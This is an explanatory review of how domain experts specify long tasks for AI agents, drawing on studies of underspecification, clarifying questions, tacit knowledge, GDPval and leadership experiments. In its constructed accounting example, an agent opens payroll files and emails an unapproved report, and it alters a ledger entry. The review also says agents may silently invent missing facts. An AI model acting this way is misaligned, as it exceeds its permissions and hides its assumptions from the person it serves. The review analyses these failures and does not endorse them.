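# How domain experts specify tasks for AI agents, and what clarifying questions add

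## What a task specification contains and how it can fall short

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. While a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent opens files, runs programs, searches databases and uses the results to choose its next step. It can repeat this process hundreds of times before it delivers anything. Programmers were the first to delegate work to agents this way. Domain experts, who know a task's field through training or long practice (a nurse, an auditor, a dispatcher), now hand over whole tasks too, mostly by writing down what they want. The task specification is all the information the agent has about the task.

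A sentence or two is enough to specify a small task. If a chatbot summarises an article in a full page, the user can ask for a paragraph instead and lose only a few seconds. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, a study of how professionals write instructions for long tasks, that this loop of prompt, output and reworded prompt breaks down when results take hours or days to arrive. The loop lets people fix mistakes and also discover what they want by seeing what they don't want. A user who sees only one result at the end of the day has to work that out beforehand. This is why people write the long documents that Petridis and colleagues describe, sometimes called mega-prompts, which can contain high-level goals, detailed instructions, worked examples, background knowledge, formatting rules and a plan for dividing up the work. In software, they can run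 to several pages and include the tests that the finished code must pass.

Another difficulty is that an agent acts as it works. It may send an email or delete a file in the second hour, and rewording the task in the sixth hour won't undo that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, claims more generally that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and more agentic.

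### The model and its harness

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines as everything in the agent except the model. In practice, the harness is the software that assembles the text the model reads at each step, passes the model's chosen actions to the tools and brings back the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described an elaborate harness that splits programming jobs of several hours among a planner, a generator and an evaluator.

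The harness affects how instructions are carried out, even if the person who writes them never looks at it. A rule in a file that the harness never loads has no effect. The harness also determines whether the model can reach the person during the work. If an agent runs overnight with nobody available to answer, asking a question only stops the job until morning.

### Goal, context and constraints

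*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on incomplete instructions, divides a specification into three parts. The goal is the desired result: the final state, the deliverables and what counts as finished. The context is what the agent needs to produce it, such as which people, records and systems the task concerns and how to submit the work. The constraints are the limits on how the agent may do so: which actions are forbidden, which data it may open, whose approval it needs and what it must leave unchanged.

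A constructed example will make this easier to follow. An accountant works for a group with a British and an Irish company, and wants an agent to prepare the month-end report for November. The accountant writes:

> Prepare the November management report for the finance committee: a profit and loss statement against budget, a balance sheet, and a short comment on every line more than 5 per cent off budget. Deliver it as a Word document. Cover the British company only. Take the figures from the general ledger, not from the draft export on the shared drive, and use the budget as revised in September. Do not post or change ledger entries, do not open the payroll files, and do not send the report to anyone until I have approved it.

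(The general ledger is a company's master record of its accounts.) The first two sentences give the goal, the next two give the context, and the last gives the constraints. These parts can come in any order and don't have to be in one place. Huang and colleagues classify information by its role in the task, wherever it appears, and some of it may be in general guidance or a tool's description. For example, the accountant's firm could put the ban on opening payroll files in a skill file, a reusable written procedure that the agent reads before doing a certain kind of task.

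*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, divides a specification differently, into four parts. It separates inputs (which file, which database, which version) from context, meaning jargon, business logic and unspoken requirements. It also defines constraints more broadly, including thresholds and filters, so the accountant's 5 per cent threshold would count as one. Under the narrower definition in *AM-BENCH*, the threshold fits better under the goal, since it determines what a finished report contains. The two groups' figures for "missing constraints" are therefore not directly comparable.

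### Ambiguity and missingness

A request is underspecified when it leaves out or blurs something the result depends on. If the wording allows several reasonable readings, the request is ambiguous. If the information is absent, researchers call the problem missingness. (Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information.) Either fault can affect the goal, the context or the constraints, which gives six kinds of gap. The table, also a constructed example, shows the accountant's request with each gap introduced separately, leaving the rest unchanged.

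| Gap | What the accountant writes instead | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | "Put something together on November for the finance committee." | Makes six slides with charts |
| Goal, missing | Names the company, the ledger, the budget and the prohibitions, but no product | Checks the ledger for errors, or stops |
| Context, ambiguous | "Use the latest figures and the current budget." | Takes the draft export, because that file has the newest date |
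| Context, missing | Asks for the report without naming a company, a source or a budget | Adds the British and Irish accounts together |
| Constraint, ambiguous | "Be careful with the ledger and with anything confidential." | Corrects a misposted invoice, carefully |
| Constraint, missing | Gives no instruction about ledger entries, payroll or approval | Opens the payroll files to explain a rise in staff costs, then emails the report to the committee |

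Some gaps are easier to see than others. A request that names no product is obviously unfinished, so the agent has good reason to stop. The request in the last row seems complete because nothing in it shows that a sentence about payroll is missing. Every figure in the resulting report may be correct, and the accountant might learn what happened only from a log of the agent's actions.

Some omissions turn the request into a different but valid one. Pu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants all users aged 18 to 34 but asks for all users. They filter such cases out of their tests, which is reasonable, because an agent that returns every user has followed its instructions. But the person who forgot the age range still gets the wrong list, and the same can easily happen when an expert forgets to mention an exception.

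On the other hand, plenty of omissions do no harm. The accountant never mentioned a currency, and an agent working from a British ledger will presumably use pounds. To choose which details to remove from a task, Pu and colleagues have a language model give each detail two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without the detail, and guessability is whether an agent could infer it from what remains. The priority of a detail is then

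priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

In the accountant's request, the currency is critical but easy to guess, so it scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The choice of the September budget is also critical, and if nothing in the files shows which budget the committee uses, it scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A writer with limited time is better off specifying details like the budget, but this requires knowing which details an outsider could guess. Experts also have tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words.

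### Asking, assuming and not noticing

An agent can sometimes fill a gap in the specification itself. If the minutes of the October meeting record that the committee adopted the revised budget, an agent that reads them does not need to ask which budget to use. If the agent cannot find the answer, it might ask the accountant. It might also state an assumption and continue, for instance with a note at the top of the report that the comparison uses the September budget. Or it might continue without noticing that there was a choice to make.

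OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows a model both to ask and to assume when a user's intent is unclear. The model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When it acts on someone's behalf, it should also limit the irreversible effects of a misunderstanding. In one example, a user gives the dates, departure airport and hotel district for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant sends a short list that includes its own guesses, such as non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, and asks whether it sounds right, so the user can fill every gap in one reply. The document also warns against asking for so many confirmations that users start approving them out of habit.

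OpenAI has since revised the document, and in October 2026 it reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on the model's judgement in situations that its instructions do not explicitly address. The advice on ambiguous requests has changed little, at least as *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it. The model should cover the plausible readings where possible, check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed. These rules describe a target, and OpenAI said in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully behave as the rules intend.

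Pu and colleagues give three reasons for an agent not to ask about everything. The person has to interrupt other work, the agent's work may stall until the answer comes, and too many questions reduce the person's trust. In their account, an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks. This value is how much the expected result improves if the agent gets the answer before acting.

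Suppose the agent considers the two budgets equally likely, and a report built on the wrong one would cost the accountant three hours of rework. Guessing then carries an expected loss of an hour and a half, and a question that takes five minutes to answer is well worth asking. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of the September budget, the expected loss drops to under two minutes, and it does better to state the assumption and carry on. (These numbers are constructed as well.)

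Even if asking would take little effort, the agent will consider it only once it has noticed that there are two budgets. The accountant can't easily tell from the finished report that the agent missed the gap, because an agent that noticed it and invented the missing information could produce an identical report. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools and interact with a user as they work, lists this kind of invention among its common failures.

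### Clarifying questions and simulated users

A clarifying question is one the agent asks the person who set the task, to learn something the specification leaves open. Huang and colleagues include requests for permission as well as information, but not the agent's checks on its own work. They would count "May I post a correcting entry?" but not rereading the ledger.

A polite, grammatical question may still be useless. "Is there anything else I should know?" leaves an accountant who believed the request was complete to work out what is missing. "The folder holds a January budget and a September revision; which one does the committee use?" identifies the missing detail and takes one word to answer. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) treats using the answers as part of the same skill as asking the questions. The system under test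 interprets each answer and finishes by writing a complete version of the request, ideally for the person to confirm.

To test clarifying questions, researchers need someone to answer them. An accountant would be expensive to employ for thousands of test runs, and might not give the same answer twice. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who set the task. They usually start with a complete task, remove some details, and give those details to the simulated user but not to the agent. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user receives an ambiguous question, its intended meaning and some background that the agent never sees. It answers in one sentence from that material and dismisses any question the material does not cover. The simulated user of Pu and colleagues answers only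 questions about the removed details, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, uses a fixed script instead, so every model that asks about sort order gets the same reply, "Sort it descending".

Simulated users of this kind are unusually easy to deal with because they are always available and have the missing fact in front of them, already in words. *AppWorld-UL* includes a manual review of whether a human with the same knowledge would respond similarly, which is a sensible check on the replies but assumes the human has that knowledge. A working accountant may never have put the fact into words, or may not understand what the agent is asking for. An agent that does well with a simulated user has shown that it can obtain a fact somebody has ready. Helping an expert to work out the fact is harder, and showing that an agent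 can do this requires evidence from real experts.

Four questions matter to a domain expert considering handing over a long task. Can experts specify their work precisely enough for an agent to do it? Does skill at instructing staff carry over to instructing agents? When the specification has gaps, do the agent's questions reveal them? And which edge cases would only a specialist think to raise? An edge case is an unusual situation in which the usual method gives a wrong or harmful result. In the November report, it might be a line that is exactly on budget because a one-off refund has hidden an overspend. Under the 5 per cent rule, that line needs no comment, but an experienced accountant would want one.

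## Why experts leave out part of what they know

An accountant who has closed the books every month for twenty years would probably notice a refund that hides an overspend. But even a careful accountant could easily leave it out of a written request for the November report. People find a skill harder to describe as they get better at it, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

### Automatic steps, invented reasons and recognition

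The most obvious reason is practice. A trainee reconciling a bank account thinks about every step. After a few hundred reconciliations, the steps need little attention, and few of them come to mind when someone asks for a description. Clark et al. (2010), writing about workplace training, divide the knowledge behind a complex task into controlled knowledge, which is conscious and conceptual, and automated knowledge, which is unconscious and procedural. They recommend that trainers capture the thinking behind a task as well as the visible actions.

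People rarely notice that they have lost these steps, and they still give reasons when asked. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviews the evidence and concludes that people often cannot observe how they reach a judgement, and explain it by whatever cause seems plausible. In one of their own studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

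The finding means that a specification can be wrong as well as incomplete, because an expert may sincerely write down the textbook rule while following a different one. It may apply less to experts than to shoppers comparing stockings, who have no training. An auditor who follows a written standard, for example, can presumably report that standard correctly.

Experts also misjudge their readers. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked experts, people with intermediate experience and novices to predict how long a novice would need for a complex task. In a second study, Hinds varied people's expertise experimentally. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions. They underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this helped little.

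Hinds measured predicted times, not written instructions, but deciding what to include in a specification takes similar judgement. An expert who overestimates what an outsider can guess will leave out too much. An agent is also an unusual outsider, since it may have better knowledge of accounting standards than the accountant but no information about the firm.

Experts may never have held some of their knowledge as rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot say which features they go by. He accepted that a police witness can communicate this kind of knowledge by assembling a good likeness from printed noses and mouths, but the witness still cannot explain how they match each feature to their memory.

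The police kit suggests a way around the difficulty, though it doesn't refute Polanyi's point. An accountant who can't say what makes a ledger line look wrong might still be able to mark twenty lines that do. Examples can convey some of what a rule would miss, but the agent has to work out what they have in common.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists ran into these problems in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions, such as a diagnosis, from large sets of hand-written if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and went back to the specialist with its mistakes. The work was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of the field's founders, called this process of knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

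With language models, an expert's knowledge no longer has to be translated into formal logic before a machine can use it, but the expert still has to put it into words. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe an agent they built at the Chinese technology company Tencent to help bank managers review staff performance. The agent had access to all the relevant data, but when a manager asked why one region had reached only 80 per cent of its deposit target, it replied with more figures because nobody had specified which causes it should consider. Yu and Zhao criticise older methods of knowledge engineering for assuming that experts can make their knowledge fully explicit. As an illustration, they describe an expert who is asked to justify linking a poor result to an inventory problem and answers, "I just see the pattern." They did not measure how often this happens.

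Psychologists and training designers responded with cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for drawing out the decisions and cues behind skilled work. Militello (2026) looks back on more than thirty years of research on these methods. The details vary, but the methods typically approach the problem in several ways, as one medical example shows.

In *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, researchers wanted a complete account of how to insert a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein, in this case through the neck. They began with a list of steps from the published literature. They then went through four stages with an expert:

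1. The expert performed the procedure on a mannequin while cameras recorded it, explaining it as if to a first-year resident. The researchers set up the mannequin as a patient with low blood volume, which makes the procedure difficult.
2. The expert went over the necessary steps again from memory, adding any that they might have left out.
3. The researchers transcribed both accounts into their list.
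4. An interviewer played back the video and went through the steps with the expert.

Each stage makes up for a weakness in another. Performing the task brings out steps the expert no longer thinks about, and a difficult patient calls for decisions that an easy one would not. The video makes it harder for the expert to give a tidy explanation that doesn't match what happened. For the month-end report, the equivalent would be to record the accountant's screen during a messy month, then go through the recording with them and ask why they opened each file.

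Interviewing one expert is usually not enough to capture a whole procedure. In a dissertation on algebra teaching, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis*, the researcher interviewed four expert teachers, merged their accounts into one list and had a fifth teacher verify it. The dissertation cites earlier work on software debugging in which three experts were needed. This process takes skilled labour, which limits it to procedures that many people will learn. A language model can also lead the interviews, but the expert still has to take part.

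### Where the 70 per cent comes from

People who teach cognitive task analysis often quote a figure for how much experts omit. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, which describes a training course, Yates, Feldon and Clark state flatly that when experts describe a complex task, they leave out about 70 per cent of the decisions they make in doing it. The figure covers only decisions, a detail easily lost when people repeat it. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) make a broader claim in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, writing that research in various fields suggests experts often omit critical information. They compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt in the femoral artery.

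*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports counts that match the 70 per cent. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared transcripts of the lessons with a reference list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | On the reference list | Average number omitted | Share omitted, as reported |
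|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The figure for decisions therefore comes from three people and five decisions. All the rows together give about 28 omissions out of 46, or 60 per cent. The experiment shows the kind of evidence behind such a number, though it probably isn't the origin of the slogan, since the researchers present their result as support for earlier findings.

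The researchers built the reference list from interviews with three additional surgeons, not by observing operations. An "omitted" step is therefore one that other surgeons mentioned under structured questioning, and a surgeon who simply works differently would seem to have forgotten something. The experts said how to perform an action for only 13 per cent of the action steps, but the transcripts leave out anything they showed with their hands, so a student in the room may have learned much more. For an agent that receives only the expert's words, though, it is right to count only what the transcript contains.

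The same experts then took part in cognitive task analysis interviews. On average, they described 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting. Prompting by a trained interviewer raised this to 31, but about a third of the steps were still missing.

None of this supports a general rule that experts say only 30 per cent of what they know. A cricothyrotomy is a short manual operation, whereas a management report consists largely of figures and prose that the accountant can look at while writing the request. Some of the evidence for the interviews' benefits is also weaker than it seems. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies comparing courses based on cognitive task analysis with experts' unaided explanations did not separate the source of the content from the way the designers taught it, so better teaching could explain part of the courses'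 advantage.

Some experts do state their rules readily. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, interviewed two experts, one in simulation software and one in data visualisation, for an agent that draws charts of engineering simulations at Siemens. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used open questions and example tasks. The experts gave rules that the researchers could use directly. For instance, the agent should first check whether the simulation's results have settled down, and a plot of their history should show no more than two variables. Evaluators rated the agent's output at 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.85 for a simpler system without the experts' rules.

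The gain shows that the rules were useful, but nobody counted what the experts had left out. Charting conventions are also well suited to being written down as rules, because much of a visualisation expert's job is explaining them to other people. Experts who regularly teach or correct others may have ready explanations that those who work alone lack.

### How much of a judgement fits into words

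Even a patient interviewer can only collect what an expert can put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much that leaves out. They divide a field's shared preferences into a verifiable part, which a computer program can check; an articulable part, which written criteria can convey; and a tacit part, which is still predictable but which neither programs nor written criteria capture. For an academic paper, a program might check that the experiments can be reproduced, and a written criterion might ask whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. Their example of the tacit part is elegant presentation. Random noise and purely personal taste fall outside all three.

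The researchers gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including mathematics, software, law and fiction. They did not ask anyone to explain a preference. They used decisions that people had already made, such as which code changes a project accepted, which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted for. From these they set up 42 prediction tasks, and for each they built three predictors:

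- One used only the results of small programs.
- One added written criteria, which a language model applied to every text.
- One, the full model, also learned directly from the texts and the decisions.

They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, a measure known as AUC. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that words can capture is

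articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For votes on short stories in a Reddit writing forum, the predictor with written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The predictor's margin above 0.5 was about 57 per cent of the full model's (0.165 ÷ 0.292).

Criteria the researchers failed to find seem to explain little of the gap between the criteria's score and the full model's. Going from 8 criteria to 144 on the same task raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665. The researchers then used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed, and estimated that finding the remaining criteria would raise the score to at most 0.668. The full model may also use clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Correcting for such clues lowered its score by about 0.05, which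 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable part of people's preferences in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. These are averages, and individual tasks varied more widely. Even in software, the criteria missed as much as 28 per cent on some tasks. Programs alone sometimes did much worse than written criteria. On a mathematics forum, checks of mathematical correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, scoring at most 0.55, while criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" scored about 0.65.

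These results are more encouraging for a specification than they may look. Choices by editors and juries were the easiest to put into words, and votes by large crowds were the hardest. Expert-made lists of the best stories showed no gap. Within each type of judgement, the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging (correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks). An accountant who writes a request and then judges the report is a single judge, so the gap may be smaller, but the study sets aside that accountant's personal taste as noise.

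Algorithms, not human experts, found the 144 criteria by searching thousands of labelled examples, and language models refined the wording. The articulated shares are therefore closer to a ceiling on what writing could achieve than to an estimate of what a busy professional would write. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, only that they have ruled out a number of other explanations. Their texts were already finished, so the results concern what people like in a piece of work and don't directly show the steps that produced it.

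Two people who read texts from the gap could name a feature that most of the texts shared, such as clear writing, a surprise or a new approach, but they had trouble describing it further. An expert can easily write "make it clear" in a specification, but the agent then has to work out what that means.

More rules may not be the best response. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

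### Professionals with time and reviewers

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) provides the best-documented case of experts specifying work for AI systems under good conditions. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks. They had at least four years of experience, 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, background check, training course and quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The professionals produced 1,320 tasks, each with a written request, a finished piece of work and, usually, some reference files. A task took a professional about seven hours on average.

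No task was accepted as first written. A language model screened each one for errors and omissions, and the writer decided whether to accept its suggestions. A general reviewer then checked that the task met the project's requirements. Next, a reviewer from the writer's occupation checked whether a colleague could complete the task with the context provided. A third reviewer exchanged comments with the writer until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

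The experts who later graded the work also rated the requests. In the public set of 220 tasks, they considered 89 per cent well specified, 8 per cent underspecified and 3 per cent overspecified. This is good evidence that experienced people can specify a long task well enough to satisfy others in their profession. However, the experts rated the finished requests, so their ratings don't show how good the first drafts were or how much each review improved them.

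The raters were also fellow professionals, who can fill a gap in a request without noticing it, and one result suggests that this matters. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, made for these tasks contained stray black squares. OpenAI's researchers eliminated the squares with a general instruction to avoid unusual characters and look at files before submitting them. Graders also preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often with the instruction. The researchers thought of it because they had studied the model's failures. An accountant would hardly think of telling a colleague to check a report for black squares, and neither would a reviewer from the same profession.

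A well-specified request did not settle what counts as good work either. When two experts compared the same pieces of work for the same request, their agreement averaged 71 per cent.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much the detail in the requests mattered. They cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, removing information such as where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work lower when it had the shorter prompts, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Because the researchers removed several kinds of information together, the test does not show which kind mattered most. Newer models may also be better at finding data without being told where it is.

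*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, adds 83 tasks to GDPval. The new tasks come from the data company Snorkel AI and cover 36 further occupations. They have a median of four hours of expert work and six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for the public GDPval tasks. Each comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the work. The study's results still use the original 220 tasks.

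The original set excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, which might have been the hardest to specify. The 89 per cent therefore describes tasks that suited a written request from the start. Specifying these tasks precisely enough took a carefully selected professional, full reference files and an average of five reviews, and graders still considered one finished request in twelve underspecified. Patwardhan and colleagues count reviews rather than hours, so it is unclear how much working time this took.

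Five reviews of the instructions would be too many for a single November report. They could be worthwhile if the accountant saves the reviewed instructions as a skill file and the agent prepares the report every month for years. Most requests to agents are written once by one person, and nobody else reads them before the agent does.

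## How instructing staff compares with instructing agents

Many experts have delegated work to people for years before they delegate any to an agent. An accountant who wants an agent to write November's report may have assigned October's to a junior colleague, with a short email and a chat the next morning. If this experience carries over, experienced managers will have an advantage when they start using agents.

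Management by delegation is the management style closest to writing a task specification. The manager sets goals and constraints, including the required quality, and lets the staff choose their methods and tools. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), this works only if the staff are skilled enough to do the whole task, have some autonomy, and get feedback both during the work and at the end. An agent has plenty of autonomy, but the person instructing it often can't judge its skill in advance or give it feedback during the work.

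### One project, two readers

Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 16 professionals to describe the same project to a colleague and to an AI. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers from a single institution, all with long experience of AI tools that work for extended periods. They imagined managing a new team member, and each chose a project that would take a few months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation. They had 20 minutes to write each version, and the researchers varied which came first. The researchers gave them no advice on how to write for either reader. Participants knew only that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models (such as GPT-5 at the time), and could search the internet, run code and write documents. The researchers then interviewed them about their choices.

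Both versions usually explained why the project mattered, what it should achieve and which questions were still open. But the versions for an AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 words for a colleague. The extra text did three main things:

- It prescribed outputs. All 16 participants did this. One asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how novel a piece of research was, with the reasoning behind it. Another wrote out a sample dialogue for a script-writing assistant.
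- It named sources. Half the participants told the AI where to look. The one planning the renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, and even social media posts by people with first-hand experience.
- It set rules for checking in. About half the participants did this. One, who wanted a literature review, required the AI to get approval for its search criteria before it searched for anything.

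The additions therefore covered the goal, the context and the constraints. The versions for colleagues had less of all three. They contained possible directions, attempts to make the project sound attractive and questions such as "would you be interested in...". Petridis et al. compare these versions to a compass and the versions for an AI to railway tracks.

In the interviews, the participants explained the difference by four beliefs about AI.

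| | The AI | A colleague | What participants wrote for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Follows the letter of an instruction and misses its purpose | Reads between the lines | Step-by-step instructions and criteria for success |
| Drive | Carries on when it should stop and ask | Works from interest and a sense of ownership | Compulsory pauses and progress reports |
| Knowledge | Knows a great deal but may apply it wrongly | Already knows the field, which is why they got the job | Approved sources and working methods |
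| Capacity | Has almost unlimited time and attention | Has little attention to spare | Everything that might be relevant |

One engineer worried that an AI told only to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. The participants' belief about capacity probably comes partly from working at a large technology company, where they rarely saw what computation cost. One openly assumed that agents and their time were free.

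Because one designer had demanded daily reports from the AI, they also felt the need to tell it that it could otherwise explore as widely as it liked. Nobody gave colleagues this kind of permission, because they assumed colleagues already had it.

The participants did not enjoy writing like this. They wanted an AI that would question the goal before starting, point out ambiguities and object to bad assumptions, and they wanted to redirect it often. One compared writing a long specification to sending commands to a Mars rover and waiting 18 minutes to find out whether he had pushed the wrong button. They still wanted the AI to differ from a human colleague in some ways. They liked being able to send it a huge pile of files without being rude, and not having to motivate or thank it. Petridis and colleagues propose rough drafts, small test runs and well-timed check-ins, but have not built or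 tested any of them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from agents in daily life and at work, similarly recommends that users be able to delegate the execution and set points at which the agent needs approval.

All 16 participants said that they had captured the whole project, but no agent or colleague carried out any of the specifications. There is therefore no evidence that the additional 171 words would have improved the work, or that nothing important was missing. A feeling of completeness is unreliable, since experts rarely notice the steps they leave out.

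The word counts also overstate how much less a colleague needs to know. A new colleague who gets 175 words of instructions was hired for having the right background and will learn more over months of meetings, while an agent may have to get all of this from the document. Petridis and colleagues also point out that clinical protocols and safety-critical engineering require strict instructions rather than general guidance, however skilled the staff are. They expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as models get better at inferring intent.

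People seem to be less controlling when they actually work with an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, which is much closer to delegating than to prescribing every step. But a typical session had about four rounds of instructions and work, so users could correct a misunderstanding at the next round, whereas the participants at Google DeepMind were writing for an AI that would work for months.

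### Leading people and leading AI agents

Beliefs about agents don't show whether people who get good results from staff also get good results from agents. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, came closer to testing this. They had 249 people each lead six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with three followers per team.

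The teams solved "hidden profile" puzzles, which psychologists use to study how groups share information. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus that had infected it, choosing from five possible answers to each question. Each member received eight clues, four shared with the whole team and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer (the fish has no yellow spotted scales, so it isn't a Yellowfish), and others were irrelevant, such as facts about migration. Nobody had enough clues to solve the puzzle alone, and the followers could talk only to the leader. The leader therefore had to ask for the clues, track the time and work out what the clues implied.

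Leaders then divided 100 points among the five answers. If the clues excluded three answers and left the other two equally likely, the correct division was 50 points each. The closer a leader came to the correct division, the higher the score.

Because the researchers assigned human followers at random, a leader whose teams kept doing well was probably the reason for their success. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for those one standard deviation below.

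Leaders' average scores with people and with AI agents had a correlation of 0.67. This figure understates how closely the two abilities are related, because six puzzles measure each ability only roughly. A good leader may have an unlucky round with people and a lucky one with agents, and this kind of noise pulls the correlation towards zero even if the underlying abilities are identical. The standard correction is

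corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability with people × reliability with AI),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between leaders. The corrected correlation was 0.81, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.88. Going from 0.67 to 0.81 implies an average reliability of about 0.83. An employer who wanted to predict someone's results with people from six puzzles with agents would have to rely on the relationship between the actual scores, which is the weaker 0.67.

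Some leaders might do well with both human and AI teams because they type fast or are good at logic puzzles. Weidmann and colleagues measured the leaders' typing speed, general reasoning and skill at solving similar puzzles alone, and adjusted the scores for these "hard skills". The correlation fell to 0.52, or 0.69 when corrected for measurement error. Most of it remained, so the leaders also had some skill in dealing with others that helped them with both people and agents.

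The chat logs give some idea of what this skill was. Leaders who asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" and "us" more often did better with both human and AI teams. Leaders who wrote more words did no better with either. Positive emotion was clearly associated with better results only when the followers were people. With AI agents, the association was less than half as strong and could easily have been due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and all five measures together accounted for only 14 per cent of the differences between leaders when they led people and 8 per cent when they led AI agents.

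### Who holds the missing facts

In the puzzle, the followers had the private clues, and the leader succeeded by drawing them out. In delegation, the person giving the instructions has the missing facts: an accountant who delegates the November report knows about the September budget, and the agent doesn't. The leader's role is therefore more like that of an agent asking clarifying questions than that of the accountant, so the puzzle doesn't show that good managers will write good specifications.

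The researchers had also specified most of the task themselves. They set the goal of each puzzle, which was the same for every leader. No leader had to define what counted as finished, forbid an action or foresee an exception. The clues were already complete sentences, so a follower who had one could pass it on, and nobody needed to put tacit knowledge into words. The finding that word count made no difference therefore doesn't support writing short specifications, since the leaders' role wasn't to supply information.

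Some of the skill could still help an expert working with an agent. Someone good at noticing when a reply hasn't settled the matter will probably be better at checking an agent's progress reports, and a habit of short exchanges helps whenever the expert can reach the agent during the work. This extension of the results is plausible, but Weidmann and colleagues did not test it. The correlation also concerns only how leaders ranked, so it would be just as high if every one of them had done worse with agents than with people.

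Supplying information requires a sense of what the other side already knows, and Riedl and Weidmann (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People got 55.5 per cent right alone, and 16 or 24 percentage points more with AI, depending on the model. A statistical model with separate abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted the answers much better than one with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.64 in the group where the researchers could measure them best, so the people who did best alone often, but not always, did best with AI.

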